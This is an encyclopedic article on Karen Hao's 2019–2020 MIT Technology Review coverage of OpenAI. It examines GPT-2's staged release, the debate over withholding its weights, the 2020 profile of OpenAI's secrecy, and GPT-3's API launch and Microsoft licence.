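# Karen Hao's 2019–2020 reporting on GPT-2, GPT-3 and Microsoft's exclusive licence

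## OpenAI, its models and Hao's reporting up to 2020

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began at the end of 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and published most of its work in its early years. Between February 2019 and September 2020, it held back a language model for fear of misuse, set up a for-profit arm, took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, then gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its newest model, GPT-3. Karen Hao covered OpenAI in those months for MIT Technology Review, a magazine about emerging technology.

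Hao joined MIT Technology Review as an AI reporter in 2018, as she told Cambridge Day in a 2025 interview. She had previously been a reporter and data scientist at the news site Quartz and, before that, an engineer at a startup spun out of Google X, Google's experimental laboratory. Her staff page at the magazine, *Karen Hao*, describes a beat centred on the ethics and social impact of AI and its uses for social good. She also wrote the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, The Algorithm. Hao says she was the first journalist to profile OpenAI. She later became the magazine's senior AI editor, moved to The Wall Street Journal, and in May 2025 published *Empire of AI*, a critical book about OpenAI and its industry.

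Four articles make up the three cases:

- 29 August 2019: MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), on the staged release of GPT-2, in which OpenAI published larger and larger versions of a model over several months.
- 17 February 2020: Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (2020), the profile of the company.
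- 14 August 2020: Hao's *A college kid's fake, AI-generated blog fooled tens of thousands* (2020), on a student who passed off GPT-3's writing as his own.
- 23 September 2020: *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), on the licence.

### Who wrote them

Hao certainly wrote two of the four articles, the profile and the August 2020 story. The Social Science Research Council's citation record for the profile lists her as its author, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) credited her the week the profile came out. A repost of the August 2020 story gives her name and the original's URL.

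The evidence that Hao wrote the other two articles is thinner. The August 2019 article has no byline in the text stored on the magazine's own domain, and neither does a surviving copy of the September 2020 article. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, quoted the September article within days and credited the magazine without naming a writer. A syndicated feed lists Niall Firth, an editor at the magazine, as the author of that article, while a later reference list that links to the original page lists Hao. Hao is the likelier author, since feeds sometimes carry the name of whoever posted a story and copies of web pages often lose their bylines, but this is an inference. For the August 2019 article, there is little evidence beyond the fact that OpenAI was on her beat. It is safest to credit the wording of both articles to the magazine and treat them as part of the coverage she contributed to.

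### Models, weights and access

Much of the argument over whether OpenAI was still "open" depends on what it means to have access to a language model, a program that predicts the next piece of text. The program assigns a probability to every word or fragment of a word that might follow a passage, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. It can continue any text this way. In its September 2020 article, the magazine compared GPT-3 to a powerful autocomplete that could produce an essay from a first sentence, or the layout of a web page from a few lines of HTML.

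The model acquires this ability in training, when it works through an enormous body of existing writing. At each step, a procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion.

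The file containing a model's learned parameters is called its weights. At two bytes per number, the weights of the largest GPT-2 take up about 3 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle. Those of GPT-3 take up about 350 gigabytes, which requires roughly ten of the data-centre chips on sale in 2020. Anyone with the weights and the hardware can run the model in private, train it further on other text, remove its safeguards and pass copies on. Once the file is public, its maker has no practical way to get it back.

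An API (application programming interface) provides much narrower access. The user sends text over the internet to the company's servers, which run the model and return the output. The company keeps the weights on its servers and can log requests, charge for them, turn applicants away, and change or withdraw the model at any time. OpenAI opened an API to GPT-3 in June 2020. In September, OpenAI (2020) described the API as its first commercial product and reported receiving tens of thousands of applications.

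There is a safety argument for offering GPT-3 through a controlled API. The model accepts any text as input, so nobody can list its possible uses in advance. Participants at a workshop summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) observed that the API let OpenAI constrain those uses more easily than open-sourcing the model would have. They also raised the unresolved questions of who gets access and why, and how a large community of outsiders can probe a model for possible misuse if the company decides who may use it.

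Offering a model through an API keeps its weights private, which suits a laboratory worried about misuse and one that hopes to sell access equally well. OpenAI's choice of an API is therefore very weak evidence of which motive weighed more. A reporter has to look instead at what OpenAI promised, what it needed to pay for and what it told its own staff.

Openness also comes in degrees, which participants in the 2019 and 2020 debate often conflated. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) classes a model as open-weights when its developer publishes the parameters and architecture, as the French company Mistral did under a licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Full open source requires more, including the training code and details of the data. By that standard, Microsoft's later Phi models are only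 open-weights, because Microsoft released the weights but withheld much of what an outsider would need to reproduce the models.

The magazine's two unsigned articles use the word "code" loosely. In August 2019 it wrote of OpenAI withholding GPT-2's "full code", and in September 2020 of Microsoft's access to GPT-3's "underlying code". The code that defines a model of this type is short, and OpenAI had published GPT-2's in February 2019 along with the smallest version. It mainly withheld the weights of the larger versions. A reader who takes "code" literally will miss why that decision mattered, because competent programmers could rewrite the code in days, while new weights required a large collection of text and an expensive training run.

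### The promise and the money

Rivalry with Google was part of the idea for OpenAI from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If so, he suggested, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of founders' correspondence released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

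OpenAI publicly announced its founding in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate ...". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Later critics, including Hao, judged the company against these statements.

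The same announcement said that OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion and that the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. The $1 billion figure, which has caused confusion ever since, was a pledge. In a March 2024 post answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI said that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk had pressed for a much bigger number so that the venture would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and had offered to cover whatever other donors did not. According to the post, the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. OpenAI had a reason to stress the shortfall, since it was defending itself against Musk, but the gap between the pledge and the receipts is far too large to be explained by emphasis.

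In September 2020, the magazine wrote that OpenAI had "raised its initial billion dollars" on the promise of benefiting humanity, and counted Microsoft's money as a second billion. By OpenAI's figures, it had collected perhaps an eighth of the first billion. That makes its claim of financial need easier to believe than if it had raised the full amount, whatever one thinks of its decision to seek investors. The article also presented the original OpenAI as an alternative that would rely on neither corporate nor government money. This was too generous to the founders, because the 2015 list of donors included Amazon Web Services and the Indian software company Infosys.

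OpenAI's need for money grew quickly. In early 2016, in emails OpenAI later published, the founders discussed how to recruit the best people in the world and produce something significant within six to nine months, to show that they were "for real". By 2017, according to OpenAI's March 2024 post, they had concluded that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the learning and reasoning powers of a human mind, would take billions of dollars a year in computing. They discussed a for-profit structure but could not agree with Musk on who should control it, and he left the board in February 2018.

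Two months later OpenAI published its charter, a short statement of principles. It declared that the company's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity, and promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first. The charter also said that OpenAI expected to need substantial resources, and that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future. OpenAI said this ten months before it withheld GPT-2, and more than a year before Microsoft invested. The charter therefore counts against the idea that OpenAI thought of the safety reason only afterwards, though it does not show that safety was the real reason. The text carried great weight inside the company. The Next Web, in its piece on Hao's profile, described it as having "assumed a quasi-religious quality".

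OpenAI introduced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019, 25 days after it announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. It called OpenAI LP a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn a return only up to a fixed multiple of their investment. The multiple was 100 for the first round, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the whole organisation. Investors had to accept that the charter came before their returns, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake.

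It was disputable from the first day whether this was a real limit. A cap of 100 times would affect investors only if the company became one of the most valuable in history, which was the case OpenAI had in mind. The arrangement was also awkward to describe in a news story. In August 2019 the magazine called OpenAI "a small San Francisco-based for-profit", leaving out the nonprofit above it. A year later, GeekWire mentioned both the nonprofit and the for-profit. The September 2020 article accurately describes OpenAI as breaking from "its pure nonprofit status to set up a for-profit arm".

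Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI on 22 July 2019. The magazine later reported that the investment was split between cash and credits that OpenAI could spend only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The two companies would build new supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would "become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider", as quoted in Strategic Finance's *A Written Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. Microsoft would also become the "preferred partner for commercializing new AI technologies".

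OpenAI explained the second term in its own post that day. It said that its research needed a great deal of capital, and that building a product was the obvious way to raise it but would mean changing its focus. It intended instead to "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The licence of September 2020 therefore carried out a plan that OpenAI had made public 14 months earlier, but that plan did not include an exclusive licence. In July 2019, exclusivity applied only to the supply of cloud computing. Strategic Finance obscures this difference by inserting "exclusive use of GPT-3" into its quotation from the 2019 announcement, which was published ten months before OpenAI first described GPT-3. OpenAI did go on to release a product, the API, in June 2020.

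Hao told Cambridge Day that the new structure and Altman's arrival as chief executive had suggested to her that a lot was shifting at OpenAI, so she pitched a profile to her editor. She spent three days at the company's office in August 2019, within weeks of the Microsoft announcement and in the same month the magazine reported on GPT-2. She remembers arriving with "a very open mind" and quickly becoming sceptical. She was speaking six years later, as the author of a book critical of the company, so the articles she wrote at the time are better evidence of how her view developed.

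## August 2019: the staged release of GPT-2

In August 2019, the month of Hao's visit, MIT Technology Review ran an article following up on OpenAI's decision six months earlier to release only the smallest version of GPT-2. OpenAI had announced the language model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor and was trained on about 8 million web pages, which OpenAI collected from links that Reddit users had rated well. Given an opening line, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI published a technical paper with the smallest version, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the collection of web pages.

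OpenAI said it was withholding the model because of possible misuse. People might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, post abusive or fake content on social media, and produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI acknowledged that a good sample took a few tries, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. It called the decision to withhold the model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the delay would give researchers time to discuss what to do while few organisations had such a model.

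OpenAI's February announcement included no plan to release the larger versions, only a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, when it published the second-smallest version and began sharing the two larger ones with selected partners. In August, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* stated that OpenAI "chose a staged release process" and treated February as the first step. MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI "revised its stance" in May, which fits the documents better than OpenAI's own account.

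| Release | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

The magazine correctly put the first three releases at 8%, roughly a quarter and half of the full model's size. These figures also hold for the slightly lower parameter counts that OpenAI first gave (117, 345 and 762 million). But halving a model's parameters does not halve its capability. When researchers later asked people to rate news stories written by the two largest versions, the scores were almost the same.

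### An alarming headline on a balanced story

Will Knight, not Hao, wrote the magazine's first news story on GPT-2, as the byline on the Social Science Research Council's repost confirms. *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) came out on the day of the announcement. It opened with a false report, which GPT-2 had generated from a single line, that Russia had declared war on the United States. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Knight that he expected the technology to mature in "one or two years" and that it could then be used for disinformation or propaganda. Knight warned that the model often produced "superficially coherent gibberish". He also quoted Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, who was less worried because people can easily write fake news themselves.

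In August, the magazine emphasised fake news even more, with a headline about OpenAI's "fake-news-spewing AI". GPT-2 could write fake news if prompted, just as it could write poems or complete lines of code. But the article reported that OpenAI had not found anyone trying to use the model maliciously. Editors often write headlines, so this one is poor evidence of what the reporter thought.

The text is much calmer. The first paragraph gives two views among researchers, that withholding GPT-2 was "a smart precaution" and that it was "a publicity stunt", and then OpenAI's own view that it was an important experiment. The magazine did not name anyone who held the second view, but Jeremy Howard had reported similar accusations a day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he described a largely negative reaction from academic language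 researchers, who accused OpenAI of trying to generate "media hype". Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, thought the academics had missed why the public was amazed. Neither he nor the magazine offered evidence about OpenAI's motives, and the article does not mention the possibility that OpenAI might want to license the model later.

After summarising OpenAI's report, the magazine quoted four outsiders:

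- Peter Eckersley, director of research at the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment" that had got researchers debating how to publish risky work. The magazine noted that OpenAI was a member of the Partnership.
- Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying.
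- Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, thought GPT-2 too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but saw value in the precedent.
- Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent and questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

This is a fair spread of opinion, though the four were less detached than they might seem. The magazine mentioned that Etzioni's institute had used a staged release for its own model, Grover, but not that Huyen had commented on a draft of OpenAI's report. None of the four claimed that holding GPT-2 back had prevented any harm. Eckersley praised the debate and Huyen praised the example, so the favourable comments were mostly about how to handle future models.

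Clark similarly argued that if researchers succeed in building AGI, they will need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that where none exist "you have to generate [your own] evidence". This argument is hard to test, because the staged release could have been useful practice even if GPT-2 was harmless. The story had an alarming headline but ended with Clark giving OpenAI's preferred justification, without a reply from a critic.

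### How convincing were GPT-2's news stories?

The one research finding the magazine described came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who worked with OpenAI on a study at Cornell University. According to the magazine, the average reader took GPT-2's text for real news "nearly as often" as articles from The New York Times. OpenAI's post on the August release said that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. "Nearly as often" describes those figures reasonably well, but the magazine's sentence leaves out how the researchers got them.

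The researchers gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a real Times article and had it write the rest. Each of the three larger versions produced 20 continuations, and readers saw only the three or four most readable. According to OpenAI's August report, readers found the selected samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. Quality varied even among the selected samples.

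The study therefore measured what GPT-2 could do with a human editor who threw away at least four-fifths of its output. OpenAI defended the selection as a simulation of a real disinformation operation, in which someone would also pick the best drafts. That makes the study a sensible test of that threat but a poor measure of the model's typical output, which a reader of the magazine would probably have had in mind. The study's readers also judged whether an article was credible, not whether it was genuine. In the group that OpenAI cited, 17% did not find the real Times articles credible.

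In October, Kreps and McCain ran a better test of typical output, in which nobody picked the samples. OpenAI added it to the November version of its report. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three versions of GPT-2, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar text. About 200 people per version, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

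Some of the stories contained glaring errors, and one reader complained of a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars. Many readers could not follow the logic and some suspected "fake news", but none wrote that they thought a machine had written the story. These results support the magazine's general point better than the study it cited, although they cover only one news topic and came two months after the article.

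### What OpenAI could monitor

The magazine wrote that after careful monitoring OpenAI "had not yet found any attempts of malicious use". OpenAI's own claim was narrower. The company had watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and had consulted security experts and officials. It found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in public forums, but it did find people discussing misuse, including "a small number of cases of explicit public plans". The people involved showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

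OpenAI knew least about state-backed groups, which were the most able to do harm. They are hard to monitor, and OpenAI wrote that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Its finding is therefore some evidence about amateurs and moderately skilled programmers but very little about governments, and the magazine's summary was more reassuring than that evidence justified. Howard had argued in February that a foreign power was the most likely serious abuser.

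OpenAI also believed that media attention to GPT-2's first release had prompted the talk of misuse. MIT Technology Review had contributed to that attention with Knight's story, and its August coverage did not mention OpenAI's view.

### The argument over withholding

Much of the case against OpenAI's decision rested on how easily others could copy GPT-2. In February, Howard had estimated that this would take ten rented servers, each with eight graphics processors, about a month and cost roughly $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. In August, *OpenGPT-2* described a copy made with about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, master's students with no previous experience of language modelling, had worked with colleagues to adapt the published code for Grover and rebuild the training text from Reddit links. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model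 got similar results to GPT-2 on most of the standard tests, and they put its weights online.

The magazine quoted Cohen and mentioned that some researchers thought successful replications had made withholding the model "moot". It left out the cost of replication and the students' inexperience, which were the best evidence for that view.

The copy does not settle the matter, because OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce the model and had claimed only that withholding it would limit their number for a while. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but six months passed before Gokaslan and Cohen released a full-size copy. Their success also depended on work that others had shared openly, particularly the Grover code. Announcing a replication was also easier than verifying one. Connor Leahy, another student who tried, conceded in *Addendum: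 Evaluation of My Model* that the resulting model was not identical to OpenAI's and that the evaluation had mixed training data with test data.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown copy as a warning that a capable bad actor could have done the same and used the model before defenders were ready. On either reading, OpenAI could delay the spread of GPT-2 but not prevent it, so the merit of its decision depends on whether people used the delay well.

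Cohen thought it had harmed the most important work, learning to detect machine-written text. Cohen told the magazine that large language models were the best available tools for detecting their own output. There was evidence for this from Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built Grover and reported that its largest version could identify text from Grover models with 92% accuracy.

OpenAI's own tests were less favourable to Cohen. A simple classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of words could tell the full GPT-2's text from human writing with 93% accuracy when the model chose each word from its 40 likeliest candidates. Without that limit, accuracy fell to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The full GPT-2, used as a detector without further training, was only 83% to 85% accurate on text written with the 40-word limit. Much detection research therefore needed samples of GPT-2's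 writing more than it needed the weights, and OpenAI had published a large set of samples in May.

But an abuser who has the weights can change how the model writes by fine-tuning it (training it further on a chosen kind of text). After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the same kind of detector was right only 76% of the time. Outsiders could study that threat with the smaller versions, but not with the full model unless they were partners or had trained their own. Cohen's objection was valid on this point, though narrower than it appeared in the magazine.

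Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, objected on other grounds in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that deceive, and argued that restricting access is the only defence against the first kind, but that deception loses most of its power once people know about it. Photoshop did little damage, in Zhang's view, because everyone knows that photographs can be altered. The comparison is useful, but people can learn that machines write convincing text without anyone publishing the weights, and GPT-2 had plenty of publicity. Zhang added that if OpenAI still wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date. Zhang had to correct the article's criticism of GPT-2's writing because it was based on a link to the wrong samples. The actual unselected samples were much closer in quality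 to those OpenAI had picked.

The research that OpenAI's partners did during the delay is the best evidence for withholding the full model. Besides the Cornell surveys, a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models produced mostly consistent propaganda for each ideology, and in a small test Grover's detector missed most of it. OpenAI had this evidence before it released the full model. There were also signs that OpenAI had set a precedent. The Allen Institute held back the larger versions of Grover, and the company Hugging Face decided against releasing some of its models. Yet Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back.

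On balance, the delay produced useful research at a modest cost to outsiders, and nobody has shown that it prevented any harm.

### Full release and the return to open weights

In November 2019, OpenAI released the full model with its weights, giving several reasons. The Cornell ratings suggested that the full model was only marginally more convincing than the version already available. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and others had released larger models since August. It also wanted to finish the staged release as a test case for later developers, and to help people detect GPT-2's output. The last reason was close to Cohen's argument in August.

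OpenAI's new detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use on its own. In August it had said that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a forum had a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones.

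The reasoning from the Cornell ratings also has a weakness. In August, OpenAI wrote that research on how convincing people found synthetic text made it "generally more cautious" about releasing models. In November, the new ratings made it "more inclined" to release one. These statements are compatible, because the first concerned how convincing the text was and the second how much more convincing the final version made it. But if a developer compares each version only with the one before, every increase can look small. A staged release will then tend to continue until the full model is out unless someone notices serious misuse, and OpenAI had already explained that the most capable abusers were the hardest to notice.

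OpenWebText, the dataset Gokaslan and Cohen built to train their copy of GPT-2, was still being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) noted. Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison quoted that June. He thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely.

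OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model for almost six years, although it released other kinds of model in that time. On 5 August 2025 it published two language models, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes them as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

This time OpenAI released both sizes at once and did its checks beforehand. It fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, and concluded that even then the model did not reach the level it classed as high risk. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method. OpenAI argued in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that other open models were already about as capable in biology, much as it had pointed to larger models in November 2019. Goldman reported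 in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) that OpenAI wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" about openness, while keeping its most valuable technology to itself.

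## February to September 2020: the profile and the GPT-3 stories

Hao published the profile on 17 February 2020, three months after OpenAI released the full GPT-2, but she did some of the reporting for it much earlier. In *Empire of AI*, she says she arrived at OpenAI's office on 7 August 2019, 13 days before OpenAI published its six-month report on GPT-2 and 22 days before the magazine's article about the report.

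A scene in the profile confirms the order. Hao sat in on a meeting where OpenAI's policy team discussed a draft of the post that would accompany the report. Miles Brundage, a researcher on the team, described something in the draft as part of the "success-story framing". He wanted the section to open by saying that OpenAI had done something ambitious, that others were now replicating it, and that there were reasons to think it had been beneficial.

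None of this appeared in MIT Technology Review's August article, which presented the report as an account of what OpenAI had learned. If Hao wrote that article, she already knew how the policy team hoped people would read the report. She may have been saving her material for the profile, as reporters with unusual access often do, so the article's even tone is weak evidence that she had no doubts yet. Brundage's remark shows that the report was partly advocacy, which a reader of the August article could not have known. The remark is hardly scandalous, since most organisations think about how to present their results.

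### What Hao found inside OpenAI

Hao based the profile on three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and other experts in the field. She found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said in public and how it operated in private. She wrote that fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had eroded its founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. Many of the insiders insisted on anonymity because they lacked permission to speak or feared retaliation. The interview count includes people who had not worked at OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how many employees shared her view.

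Hao's most specific evidence concerned a team called Foresight, which tested how far OpenAI could push existing methods by adding data and computing power. She reported that OpenAI kept the team's results secret for about six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage. It told employees and interns not to reveal them, and people who left signed nondisclosure agreements. In January 2020 OpenAI quietly published the findings, which showed that language models improve predictably as their size, training text and computing power grow.

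The six-month delay in publishing the paper is the profile's clearest case of private practice departing from a public statement. In its charter, OpenAI had warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, but not that it would hold back results to stay ahead of rivals. The reason matters more than the length of the delay, since many academics take longer.

Hao also reported that OpenAI was secretly building a system trained on images, text and other data with massive computing power, and that its leaders considered this the most promising route to AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI demonstrates that language models can learn to classify and generate images* mentioned that report in June 2020, when OpenAI showed that its language-model method also worked on pictures. Hao's description fits DALL·E, a version of GPT-3 that drew pictures from captions, which OpenAI presented in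 January 2021.

Hao traced OpenAI's secrecy partly to its research strategy. Some researchers thought the techniques needed for AGI already existed and that the remaining work was to "scale and assemble them", while others expected to need something entirely new. Hao placed OpenAI almost entirely in the first camp, and wrote that most of its breakthroughs came from applying far more computing power to ideas from other laboratories, which was expensive. OpenAI's leaders said they had been forced to seek investors because they lacked rich donors, whereas the Allen Institute could live on money left by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Hao thought this explained only part of the secrecy, because OpenAI had also chosen to try to reach AGI before anyone else, which pushed it to guard its research and rely on hype to attract money and staff.

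This argument is persuasive about OpenAI's incentives, but it does not show that a slower OpenAI would have served the mission better. If its leaders were right that a less careful company might otherwise build AGI first, coming second had drawbacks too. The founders had held that view since Altman's 2015 email about Google.

Hao reported that Altman had made clear to employees that OpenAI needed to make money in order to do research, not the other way round. In spring 2019, he had said in public that the company had no revenue and no current plans for any, according to the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024). That was a big change in less than a year, but OpenAI had not hidden it. Its July 2019 post on the Microsoft investment announced that it would license some of its technology. The profile therefore revealed how strongly Altman was pressing the point inside the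 company. His message still treated money as a means to research, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2015 promise to work free of any need for a financial return.

Hao was harder on the GPT-2 release than the magazine had been in August. She reported OpenAI's defence that withholding the model had been a carefully considered experiment, useful as a precedent even if it was slight overkill. But she quoted Britt Paris, a Rutgers University researcher on AI-generated disinformation, who thought OpenAI seemed to be trying to "capitalize off of panic around AI". Hao connected the episode to a history of splashy announcements that critics had accused of exaggeration. She had obtained an internal strategy document that advised treating machine-learning researchers as an audience for OpenAI's communications and antagonising them only on purpose. The document is good evidence that OpenAI managed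 its image closely, but nothing in the profile is evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity.

Hao described people who took the mission very seriously, and The Next Web noticed that she stopped short of dismissing it. Employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the charter. Hao reported that in an annual vote on when AGI would arrive, half the laboratory bet that it would come within 15 years.

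She was less impressed by OpenAI's plans for including other people's views. She found little diversity among the staff, and asked Brockman how the company would build ethics and outside perspectives into its technology. He doubted that trying to "bake in everything you might possibly need" from the start would work. Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* took this to mean that he saw ethics as an extra to add later. Brockman may have meant only that nobody can foresee every need. That position is easier to defend, but it doesn't settle who decides what to add, or when.

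### The response to the profile

Other outlets repeated Hao's criticisms in stronger terms than hers. The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *OpenAI Under Fire* that OpenAI had "swapped its ideals for cash", and attributed this claim to the magazine. The newsletter's own comment was milder. It credited OpenAI with several important breakthroughs, was happy for OpenAI's staff and investors to do well, and asked all AI organisations to share their research and avoid hype.

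Musk responded within hours on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open". He also called for regulation of all organisations developing advanced AI, including Tesla, and wrote that his confidence in OpenAI's research director, Dario Amodei, "for safety is not high". Inverse pointed out that Hao had been fairly positive about Amodei's intentions. Musk, a co-founder, was not a neutral witness, because he had left the board after a dispute over control. He had also answered "Yup" in January 2016 when OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. OpenAI published that exchange in 2024, so Hao's readers in 2020 could not have known about it.

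The most detailed objections appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI risk. In the thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review feature on OpenAI?*, one reader quoted Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Kambhampati, who had criticised OpenAI before, thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece "without an actual hit". Another reader suggested that Hao had looked for weak points, found none and attacked anyway.

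Others on the forum agreed that the tone was harsher than the content but defended the two main criticisms. One reader argued that a company called OpenAI should expect people to want openness, since most of them will never read its charter. The same reader agreed with withholding GPT-2 at first but thought OpenAI had made the model sound too dangerous and powerful to release, and also pointed to the Microsoft announcement, in which OpenAI wrote of building a platform that "will scale to AGI", with no "we hope" or "we attempt". Someone replied that OpenAI was not unusual, since people made similar complaints about DeepMind and IBM. Some thought an editor might have sharpened the headline and tone, while others held Hao and the magazine jointly responsible.

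Kambhampati's objection is right about much of the profile. The devotion to the charter, the long hours and the talk of AGI at lunch show an intense workplace rather than a dishonest one, and a reader on the discussion site Tildes found little new in the profile. But the objection is wrong about the Foresight results. Hao reported the length of the delay, the orders to employees and the commercial reason, which together were a revelation about a laboratory that said it cut back on publishing for safety.

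Altman's reaction supports this. In *Empire of AI*, Hao quotes an email he sent employees after the profile came out, in which he called it "clearly bad", though not catastrophic. He accepted her criticism that people's perception of OpenAI differed from the reality, but his remedy was mostly to adjust the public messaging. He defended the restructuring and the greater confidentiality as ways to achieve the mission. He considered the leak of internal documents the most serious problem. Hao writes that OpenAI did not speak to her again for three years.

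Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that this might be a good time to talk about "the API as a strategy for openness and benefit sharing". By February 2020, months before OpenAI announced an API or described GPT-3, he already planned to present paid access to a model as a form of openness. Hao's account of her visit has become blunter over the years. In The Guardian's *The OpenAI empire*, a podcast about her book, she said that OpenAI had claimed to be transparent and collaborative but its staff "were actually very secretive".

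### GPT-3 arrives through an API

OpenAI opened the API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, open only to applicants it approved. It gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, few organisations except big companies could run models this large, so an API would help smaller ones use them. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily by cutting off users who did harm. Unlike with GPT-2, it did not claim that the model was too risky to release.

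Hao's first OpenAI story of the summer hardly touched on any of this. *OpenAI's fiction-spewing AI is learning to generate images* (Hao, 2020), published on 16 July, explained how researchers had applied the GPT-2 method to pictures. They arranged each image's pixels in a single line, like the words of a sentence, and trained the model to predict the next one. The model, iGPT, could complete a picture from its first half in a way people would find sensible, even though it had not been given the information that images are two-dimensional.

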